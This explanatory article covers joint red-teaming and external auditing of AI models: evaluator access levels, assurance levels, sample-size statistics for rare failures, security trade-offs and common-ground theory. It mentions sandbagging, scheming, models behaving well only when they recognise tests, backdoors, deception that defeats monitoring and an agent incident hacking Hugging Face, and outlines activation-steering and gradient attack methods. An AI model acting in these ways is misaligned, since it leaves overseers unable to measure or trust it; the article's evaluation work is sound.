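# Joint red-teaming and collaborative auditing between AI developers and external evaluators

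## What joint red-teaming and collaborative auditing are

Joint red-teaming and collaborative auditing are arrangements in which an AI developer and an outside organisation together examine a model or the developer's claims about its safety. The developer gives the outside organisation access that the public does not have, for example to an unreleased model, internal documents or staff. The outside organisation contributes its own questions, test methods or judgment. The practice began with a few informal pilots in 2023, and companies now publicly promise it. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and no uniform rules govern the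 work.

### Red-teaming, evaluation and audit

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, in order to find and fix weaknesses. It came from military war games by way of cybersecurity. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recounts that few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, yet less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that point.

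People use "red-teaming" for rather different jobs. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft staff who had red-teamed more than 100 of the company's products describe the aim as imitating real attacks on a whole system, which goes further than running benchmarks on a model. Outside contractors interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described simulated attacks that look for technical risks, while several other practitioners stressed catching harmful content in advance. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed cases and literature and found that the purpose of red-teaming was often vague, and that the thing under test, the setting and the use of the results all varied. They thought that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". Readers therefore learn very little from a statement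 that outsiders red-teamed a model unless they also know what the outsiders attacked, what access they had, and what happened to the findings.

Evaluation is the broader term, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models, AI systems or the organisations that run them. It includes both a written test of virology knowledge and a week of attempted break-ins.

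An audit is narrower. It is a structured check of a stated claim about a model or a developer's practices against evidence, and it ends in a reported judgment. For example, if a developer states that its safeguards stop a novice from getting useful help with a biological weapon, an auditor can ask what evidence supports that claim and whether the evidence is good enough. A score on a virology test might be part of the evidence, but producing the score is not itself an audit. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside work on AI is still measurement and seldom confirms specific claims, partly because developers' claims tend to be too vague to check.

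Red-teaming and auditing are joint when the developer takes part. In *Evaluation reports*, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) labels its test of GPT-5 "Partnership" and its test of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 "No company involvement". DeepSeek had published R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so in principle an outsider could inspect R1 more deeply than GPT-5. But no one from DeepSeek was involved to explain how the company had trained R1 or what its own tests had shown.

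Developers can give evaluators several kinds of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect or alter the model's internal workings, including its weights. Outside-the-box access covers information around the model, such as training data, documents, logs and staff. A developer may also share checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, or the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning text it writes before answering or acting. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025.

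### Who takes part

Developers are the companies that train the models. External evaluators are outside organisations that test a model or review the developer's safety claims. In contracts and company posts, they are also called third-party assessors, auditors or, in OpenAI's case, suppliers.

Some external evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety issues that developers then fixed. AISI also belongs to an international network of such institutes, which has completed its first guidance on best practice for external evaluators, according to AISI (2026).

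The nonprofits mostly specialise. METR focuses on what models can do autonomously, and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Redwood Research studies the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. SecureBio tests for dangerous biological knowledge, and Transluce builds tools for analysing how models behave. Commercial testers include Faculty and Irregular, which works on offensive cybersecurity. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* identifies Faculty as the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture.

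Evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money, while developers usually have larger staffs, bigger computing budgets and much more time with the model. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks to test a model and often had only days.

### The 2023 pilots, and why METR would not call them audits

METR began as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left her job as a researcher at OpenAI in the summer of 2022 because she thought a neutral outside organisation should be developing these tests, TIME reported in 2024. ARC Evals separated from the Alignment Research Center and took the name METR in December 2023.

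ARC Evals' first concern was whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and spread copies of itself. In 2023 it built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Each agent was a language model inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and control loops during a test. ARC Evals gave the agents twelve tasks, ranging from retrieving information from a file system to carrying out a phishing attack from start to finish.

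Such a test depends on good elicitation, which means drawing out the strongest ability, or the worst behaviour, that a model can show. METR's researchers searched for the prompts that produced the best performance, supplied useful tools and gave models extra training on relevant tasks. If a model still fails with this help, that is some evidence that it lacks the ability, and stronger evidence than failure after one careless prompt. TIME reported that the models of early 2024 did badly at self-replication even with the help, but those systems are now long out of date.

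The harness complicates evaluation because results depend on both the model and its harness. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, told NPR that expanding the scope from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variance to the result at each step.

METR later described the 2023 work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations, and said nobody should think METR had audited GPT-4 or Claude. Some people had taken the work for an audit, perhaps partly because ARC Evals had announced on its home page that it was partnering with both companies and might one day offer certification.

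It gave three reasons. All the work took place under non-disclosure agreements, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the decision to release a model. And METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4 work supports the last point. ARC Evals saw several early versions but could not fine-tune them, that is, train them further for particular tasks, and it never had the version that OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems, which mattered for the abilities under test. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment would require experiments on the final version and fine-tuning by ARC Evals.

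An audit in the sense used here is not sound if the evaluators have too little access to gather the evidence they need, or if full confidentiality keeps their judgment from the public. The objection about release decisions is weaker, because an audit can be sound, though less useful, even if nobody has to act on it.

### Five forms of collaboration

OpenAI sorted its own outside testing into three forms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published that November.

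In an **independent evaluation**, the outside team uses its own methods and makes its own claim about what a model can do. For GPT-5, evaluators tested long-running autonomous work, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. OpenAI supplied early checkpoints and some of its internal results. Cybersecurity and biology testers had access to the model with and without its safety measures, because a refusal shows little about what the model knows.

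Several organisations also received the chain of thought, the model's reasoning text, which sometimes lets an evaluator distinguish low ability from sandbagging. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, and it can produce the same wrong answers as low ability. A model may sandbag when it shows evaluation awareness, meaning that it identifies the situation as a test, whether or not it is one.

**Methodology reviews.** In these reviews, the developer runs the tests and the evaluator examines its methods. OpenAI chose this form for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to release. Its staff tried to fine-tune the model into a serious biological or hacking threat to find out whether a malicious user could do so. Few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment. For several weeks, OpenAI shared test records and details of its approach with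 evaluators, who sent back recommendations. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to some and published its reasons for declining others.

Reviewing a test's methodology takes less work than repeating the test. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, concedes in its report on third-party assessments that a methodology review cannot catch implementation errors that only show up when somebody runs the test.

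OpenAI asked a panel of subject experts to probe ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 with biological scenarios they devised themselves, using a version trained to answer any request, however harmful. The experts scored how much the guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this probing from red-teaming, a term it uses for stress-testing specific safeguards. The experts can draw on knowledge that a fixed test would miss. However, their scores for novices are opinions, and an expert may well misjudge where a beginner would get stuck.

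The Frontier Model Forum groups external assessments by purpose. Outsiders may confirm the developer's work, test its robustness with other methods, or supplement the developer's staff with expertise it lacks. Supplementing staff is a form of collaboration, but it is closer to hired help than to a check on the developer, so not every outside expert provides independent scrutiny.

Two further forms fall outside OpenAI's list.

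**Reviews of risk reports.** A developer argues in writing that a model's risk is acceptable, and an evaluator judges whether the argument holds. In October 2025, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible (METR 2025). Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, which are removals of information before publication, usually at the developer's request. A reviewer who has seen both versions can say whether the redactions were reasonable. METR has since reviewed other Anthropic reports, including one on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 (METR 2026).

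Brundage and colleagues count the 2025 review "among the first" audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, but say that auditing in their full sense does not yet exist. Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, so the classification is not independent. The review still fits the definition, because METR checked a stated claim against non-public evidence and published a judgment, which it could not do in 2023.

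An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. Six METR employees began working inside Anthropic in October 2026, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators the next month, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Embedding lets evaluators watch training and internal use as they happen, instead of only testing a nearly finished product before release.

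One organisation may do several of these jobs at once. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists the review for Anthropic, a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the published summary of its advice on gpt-oss. According to its *Featured Research*, in 2026 METR also red-teamed the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

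### What the evidence has to answer

The first question about these many arrangements is which of them find problems that would otherwise be missed. A list of findings is not enough to answer this. When an evaluator reports a flaw and the developer fixes it, the developer's own staff might have found the same flaw a week later. An evaluator who finds nothing may have had a safe model or poor access. Telling these cases apart requires a comparison, such as giving evaluators different access to the same model or having internal and external teams work on the same question.

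The other question is when the evaluator, developer and model can be said to understand each other. An evaluator can carefully test the wrong version of a model, as nearly happened with GPT-4, where the tested versions differed from the released one. Brundage and colleagues describe developers who update a model during a test, or whose overloaded servers substitute a weaker version without notice. A developer can also misunderstand what an evaluator's result covers. The model may treat a test as real work, or the reverse, and its written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

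## What each level of access allows an evaluator to conclude

Whether an evaluator can find a problem, or rule one out, depends partly on what the developer lets it observe. In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading proprietary models relied on black-box access and a little documentation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that this limits what an audit can show. With black-box access alone, an evaluator can prove that a failure exists by triggering it, but cannot prove that there are none, because nobody can try every input and a failure may depend on a phrase that no tester would think of typing.

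White-box access helps an evaluator search for prompts that elicit harmful responses. A model's gradients show how a small change in the input would alter the output, so an algorithm can use them to guide the search instead of guessing. Some of the prompts it finds look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to write. The evaluator can also alter the model's internal state directly, or fine-tune the model to see whether a dangerous ability that safety training seemed to remove comes back.

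Access to a model's internals can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adapt its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Without internal access, an evaluator can only collect conversations and look for pandering. An evaluator with access can also train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to adapt its answers. A better classifier might still succeed, though, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

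Outside-the-box access helps an evaluator trace a fault to its cause. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child abuse material that others had overlooked. Evaluators who know what the developer has already tested can also spend their few days testing something else.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) defend black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues argue, since Cen and Alur also ask when an auditor needs more. But they overstate the case by calling black-box results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. The results are faithful only for inputs somebody has tried, and only if the model behaves the same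 way when nobody is testing it.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction p of its runs, and an evaluator watches n independent runs. The chance that none of them shows the behaviour is (1 − p)^n. To have at most a 5% chance of missing it, the evaluator needs (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the evaluator needs to watch roughly 3/p runs.

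To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, an evaluator needs about 300 runs if it occurs once in 100 runs, and about 30,000 if it occurs once in 10,000. Even at the lower rate, a model that handles a million requests a day would misbehave about 100 times a day. If each run is an agent's task lasting several hours, few evaluators could complete 30,000 of them.

Safety reports often include the claim that a harm rate has been halved. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean test should move somebody who is undecided between the old rate and half of it. With 520 prompts, the size of a public benchmark called AdvBench, a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate about 14-fold if the two possible rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, but only 1.3-fold if they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. By the same formula, a tenfold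 shift takes about 46,000 clean runs if the old rate is 1 in 10,000. Clean benchmark results are therefore decent evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones.

Evaluators can also get stronger evidence by improving their attacks instead of adding prompts. Kaur illustrates this with made-up percentages for a red-teaming campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If that campaign fails once, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to match this at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If a campaign would break 90% of both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence of safety.

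Deeper access can also reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that trying each request only once can be misleading. The study tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when asked once, but 74% at least once when each request was tried 10,000 times.

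They then estimated such rates with far fewer samples:

1. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations that pushed it towards harmful answers.
2. They sampled answers from the unsafe version, which misbehaves often enough to observe.
3. They weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the unsafe version, and averaged the results.

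With 500 samples, this method could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. Black-box access is not enough to use it, because an evaluator needs to alter the model's activations and read its probabilities. Angell and colleagues tested only small open models. Each estimate applies to only one request, and even innocent rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude.

Evaluators can also extrapolate from the queries they test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each query was to produce an unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could forecast failures at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

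### When tests differ from real use

The p in the calculation above is the rate during the test. It matches the rate in real use only if the prompts, tools and settings resemble the real ones. An agent that misbehaves only late in a long task, say after finding a password, could answer 30,000 short chat prompts without a failure.

Evaluation awareness is a worse problem. The formula assumes independent runs, but a model that recognises a test may behave well in every run for that reason. Kaur points out that the results then all depend on a single strategy, which limits how much evaluators can learn from further runs, however many they do.

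Information from outside the model, such as logs of real use, can help with both problems. An evaluator can use the logs to write prompts that resemble what users ask. It can also search them for the behaviour itself, since those runs were not tests. But an unreleased model has no logs of public use, so the evaluator would have to rely on records of the developer's internal use.

With checkpoints from before and after safety training, an evaluator can check whether the training reduced a behaviour everywhere or only on prompts that look like tests. An evaluator with access to the training data may also find that the model has already seen the test questions. A clean test result is still not proof, but the evaluator can use these materials to judge how far to trust it.

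### Three access levels and four assurance levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator, and how much time the evaluator has. It combines these into three access levels.

AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator can query the model and its checkpoints, read its chain of thought, and switch off the classifiers that block dangerous inputs and outputs. The evaluator also gets a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer shares the model's standing instructions, the tools it can use, the broad topics in its training data, and a description of its safeguards. The developer only has to make assertions about its own tests,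 for instance that the results did not conflict with the evaluator's. Charnock and colleagues think this might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.

AL2 adds grey-box access, which is limited access to the model's internals. The evaluator can fine-tune the model on its own data, change how the model picks its words, and see the probability of each word it writes. The developer also describes in detail how it ran its own tests. This level might suit a model with a significant jump in capability, and the paper calls it "clearly within reach" for companies today.

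AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator gets the model's activations and gradients, and full access to the safety classifiers. The developer also provides a detailed breakdown of the training data, complete internal test reports and transcripts, and its rules on which employees can use the system. This level might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

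AL1 and AL2 give evaluators at least 20 business days, and AL3 gives them more. The figure comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues match their levels to three standards in the Code, but they acknowledge that others may read it differently. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, which is less time than even the lowest level allows.

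The access levels describe what a developer provides, whereas Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions about the whole company deserve. They are concerned about what they call an abstraction error, in which an audit is right about what it examined but wrong about the overall risk. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's flagship product is well protected, even though staff use a riskier model internally. Or the company might connect the audited model to a new tool the week after the audit.

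Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are cumulative:

| Level | Duration | Main access | What an audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of the model; chain of thought; limited internal documents; interviews with key staff | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
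| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; all training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring; tampered hardware |
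| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The largest practical step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. The auditor mostly relies on what the company tells it at AAL-1, while at AAL-2 it reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks statistically that the model it audited is the one in use. That statistical check would have caught the mismatch in the 2023 GPT-4 work. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

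The paper's very rough estimates are that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 would cost $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible in January 2026. The paper suggests that AAL-3 could become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

The two scales do not correspond. A developer could give an evaluator white-box access to one model for five weeks, and the evaluator might know nothing about the company's other models. The basic labels also vary between papers. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next word, in black-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique, but Charnock and colleagues treat it as grey-box. Stephen Casper co-wrote all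 three papers, so the papers' shared preference for deeper access should not count as three independent judgments.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Charnock and colleagues think that if a developer refuses deep access, an evaluator can only partly make up for it with more queries or computing power. A backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, would remain very hard to find from outside even with the full training data.

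In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used simulations to test the trade-off between these resources. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to stand in for an auditor. They varied how many of the target model's layers the probe could access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was (their measure of computing power). They ran every combination 64 times and drew curves through those that performed equally well. Where two combinations on the same curve differ in that one has more access and the other more queries, an auditor could swap one resource for the other.

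For the first task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and had the probe estimate each one's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. Enlarging the probe reduced its error by 0.02 to 0.10, and extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Extra access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, which is unsurprising because a fairness gap is a property of the outputs.

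In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the model's prediction scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries, so more black-box data could not replace deeper access in this task. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe also had the number behind the prediction, by another 0.06 with the layer nearest the output, and by 0.05 with the layer nearest the input.

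The third task was to detect lies told by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. More transcripts could substitute for internal access on this task, but many more were needed. With one internal layer and 100 example transcripts, the probe scored 0.92. Without any internal layer, it scored 0.90 even with 3,000 transcripts. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98, and further layers added almost nothing for most models.

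The probes did far worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With maximum data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, giving the probes access to more of the model's internals made the results worse, perhaps because they had learned features specific to their training examples. An auditor who relied on the 0.99 score would have badly overestimated how well the probes detect lies.

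Several assumptions limit how far these numbers apply to a real audit. The researchers knew which replies were lies and could train on labelled examples, which an auditor of a new model may not have. Their curves plot whichever of the 64 runs scored best on the test data, and an auditor could not identify that run in advance. However, a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources. More "access" here meant seeing more layers, and did not include fine-tuning or internal documents. The dishonest developer swapped inputs but did not forge activations.

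Most importantly, Goyal and colleagues gave the probes examples to classify and did not use them to search for a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs. Angell and colleagues' method suggests that internal access saves the most work when failures are that rare. The simulation supports setting access separately for each audit task, but regulations should not include its exchange rates.

### Security objections and what the replies cost

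Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that even partial access carries risks, because word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and activations and gradients may help an attacker recover some of its parameters. Details of training data are trade secrets, and an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how between them. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack, and a leaked list of ways around the safeguards would help other attackers. Hosting evaluators also takes staff time and can delay a release.

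Limiting evaluators to black-box access reduces a developer's exposure to these risks but does not eliminate it. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which people used ordinary query access to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train another model on its answers.

A developer can let evaluators run their analyses on its servers through a controlled interface, so that the weights never leave. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. Evaluators can do only what the interface permits, and building one that is both flexible and secure is an open research problem. Some harmless-looking requests could let an evaluator reconstruct the weights, so the developer needs a way to object and somebody has to settle the dispute. Such disputes could take up much of a one-week access period. In a variant, the evaluator develops its tests on a mock model and then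 submits them to run on the real one. This protects the real model but makes it hard for the evaluator to investigate odd behavior that the mock did not show.

Secure enclaves are hardware-protected areas that run a program without exposing its contents to the machine's operator. They can protect the evaluator as well as the developer, because the developer does not see the evaluator's questions and so cannot prepare the model for them. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small, non-production systems, according to Brundage and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools in general need to handle large computations more efficiently. For now, an evaluator who uses an enclave may be unable to test the full model.

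On-site work is more flexible. Casper and colleagues compare it to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors. The evaluator gets direct access in a secure room at the developer's premises, but has to travel, sign confidentiality agreements and rely on the developer's equipment. Evaluators embedded in AI companies work under a version of this arrangement.

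Developers can also stage access by issuing accounts that expire, showing each person only what their task requires, or assigning different parts of the company to different auditors. This reduces what a leak can expose. But fewer people see how the parts fit together, which makes abstraction errors more likely unless a lead auditor can combine the findings.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers can "likely" manage the security risks, largely because other industries do. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a thief can use a stolen model immediately, while stolen accounts are only information. Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors of passing know-how to competitors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. Their argument is still based on incentives, without a count of actual leaks by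 either group.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without an adequate reason. The refusal would count against the company's claim, and if the company disagreed, the dispute would go to independent arbitration.

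## Theories of shared understanding and whether they fit text-based systems

An evaluator with good access can still draw the wrong conclusion if the developer or the model uses a word in a different sense. Philosophers and psychologists have studied how people avoid such misunderstandings, mostly in ordinary conversation. Their central idea is common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that the parties to an exchange know they share.

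Information is common ground only if each person knows that the others have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty, who sends Fred and Barney separate emails saying that she will be in town tomorrow. Both men know about the visit, but neither knows that the other knows. If she sends one email to both of them, the visit becomes common ground. Similarly, if a developer separately tells two evaluators that it has updated a model, each might compare its results with the other's without knowing which version the other tested.

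### Common ground and the regress of belief

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker starts from what speakers presuppose, which is what they treat as taken for granted by everyone in the conversation. Someone who says "I have to pick up my sister at the airport" presupposes that she has a sister. On the simplest account, a proposition is common ground if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end.

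Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, loosens this account because people often go along with things they don't believe. Suppose Alice mentions "the man drinking a martini". Bob knows the glass contains mineral water, but he also knows whom she means, so he lets it pass. Bob accepts the description, meaning he treats it as true for the purpose of the conversation. A proposition is then common ground if all members of the group accept it, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. A developer and an evaluator do something similar when they assume, for a test, that an attacker already has a stolen password.

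Stalnaker calls a context defective when the parties presuppose different things. Bob could easily adjust in the martini example, but he can't always. If Alice gestures vaguely towards several women and says that "she" is a senator, Bob can tell that Alice has one of them in mind, but not which one. A defective context can also go unnoticed. In Stalnaker's logic, when a group has a common belief, they also commonly believe that they have it. But they can lack a common belief without commonly believing that they lack it.

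In *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, Clark and Marshall (1981) pointed out that a speaker who had to check every level in the endless series of beliefs before saying "the cold asparagus" would never finish, yet people choose such phrases in seconds. In a group of n people, even the first four levels contain n + n² + n³ + n⁴ beliefs about who believes what. By the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's count, that is 30 for two people, 340 for four and over 11,000 for ten. According to *Multiple Perspectives Theory*, Clark and Marshall suggested that people instead use heuristics based on what they have seen and said together.

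The psychologist Herbert Clark develops this answer in *Using Language* (Clark, 1996), taking a definition from the philosopher David Lewis. A proposition p is common ground for a group if there is some basis b such that:

1. everyone in the group has information that b holds;
2. b indicates to everyone that everyone has that information;
3. b indicates to everyone that p.

In Clark's example, he is examining a conch shell on the beach when his son walks up, and the two look at it together. The basis for their shared understanding is the scene, in which each sees the shell and sees the other looking at it. They could work out the higher levels of belief from this scene, but they don't have to.

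Both parties need the same basis for what they believe they share. Clark imagines that he and his son both believe they share the expectation that he will be home at six. Clark believes it because of a note his son never read, and his son believes it because of a different note Clark never received. They happen to agree, but neither has a good reason to think they do. People can also be wrong about what they share. Clark might assume they both think the shell is a snail's, and learn otherwise only when his son asks, "What snail shell?"

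The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes part of the case against the endless series. A finite mind can represent the series with a short formula, such as "everyone believes this at every level", without checking each level. It is harder to say whether anybody has infinitely many distinct beliefs. Lewis's account avoids this question because it requires only reasons to believe. The basis gives people a reason to believe at every level, but they form only the few beliefs they need.

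### How people ground what they say

Grounding is how parties establish that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) divides it into two phases. In the presentation phase, a speaker offers an utterance for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it.

One example comes from a recorded British conversation. A man asks how much time off Norman gets. His partner says "pardon", so he repeats the question, and the partner answers "oh, only Friday and Monday". That answer shows that the partner took the question to be about days. If he had replied "about six hundred pounds a month", he would have revealed a misunderstanding. The first man could still have objected to the answer. The two of them can tell only afterwards when they had understood each other.

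Clark and Schaefer distinguish four states a listener can be in: not noticing the utterance, noticing it without hearing it properly, hearing it correctly, and understanding what the speaker meant. "Pardon" usually signals that the listener noticed but did not hear. They also rank the evidence of understanding, roughly from weakest to strongest:

- continuing to pay attention;
- starting a relevant next contribution, such as an answer;
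- acknowledging, as with "uh huh";
- demonstrating understanding, for example with a paraphrase;
- displaying the speaker's words verbatim.

An acceptance is also an utterance, so it might seem to need accepting too. Clark and Schaefer propose that people expect weaker evidence of understanding with each acceptance. For example, one speaker gives a book's number as "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the other says thanks and moves on.

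The ranking works better for telephone numbers than for ideas. Verbatim repetition shows that a listener heard the words, but an engineer can read back a file name correctly and still open the wrong file. Repetition is especially weak evidence of understanding when it comes from a language model, which can copy a question into its reply without identifying what the question refers to.

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) argues that people in conversation aim for the mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", not for perfect understanding. The criterion gets stricter when details matter. In one set of calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated back the number the operator gave them over 70% of the time. Two people can also apply different criteria to the same exchange. A father teaching his five-year-old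 to work a machine may keep testing him long after the boy thinks he has understood. Similarly, a developer may find it tiresome when an evaluator with a stricter criterion asks for the third time which version of a model is running.

Clark and Brennan argue that people also try to minimise the combined work of both parties, from the start of a contribution until its acceptance. A speaker who is unsure of a name may therefore try it and let the listener correct it. One speaker in their data mentions "a man called Annegra?", the listener supplies "Allegra", and the conversation goes on. Getting the name right first time would have taken longer, or might have been impossible.

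Repair is the process by which speakers notice and correct a misunderstanding. The standard account is *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977) by Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks. Speakers get the first chance to correct themselves, during their own turn. Listeners can then ask for a correction, and speakers get another chance after hearing the reply. Clark and Brennan attribute the preference for self-correction partly to effort, since a repair that the listener starts usually takes extra turns. But sometimes only the reply exposes the problem. In one of Clark and Schaefer's conversations, a man asks who "evaluates" a property and is told about the building society's surveyor. He then explains that he meant the person who decides the asking price.

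### What text makes easier and harder

Clark and Brennan describe a medium by eight properties. The classifications of face-to-face talk and email are theirs, and the last column applies their definitions to ordinary text chat with a model.

| Property | Meaning | Face-to-face talk | Email between organisations | Chat with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both are in the same physical surroundings | Yes | No | No |
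| Visibility | They can see each other | Yes | No | No |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | Yes | No | No |
| Cotemporality | One receives roughly when the other produces | Yes | No | Usually |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | No | No |
| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order, without unrelated exchanges in between | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reviewability | They can reread earlier messages | No | Yes | User: yes. Model: only text still in its input |
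| Revisability | A sender can revise privately before sending | No | Yes | User: yes. Model: partly, if it reasons first |

Of the media Clark and Brennan classified, the closest to model chat is two people typing at linked terminals. But in model chat, a user can often edit an earlier message after the model has replied and generate a new reply, and the model then has no access to the discarded exchange. Clark and Brennan's concept of revisability covers only changes made before a message is sent. Later edits matter a lot for audits because they make a transcript a less secure shared basis than it looks.

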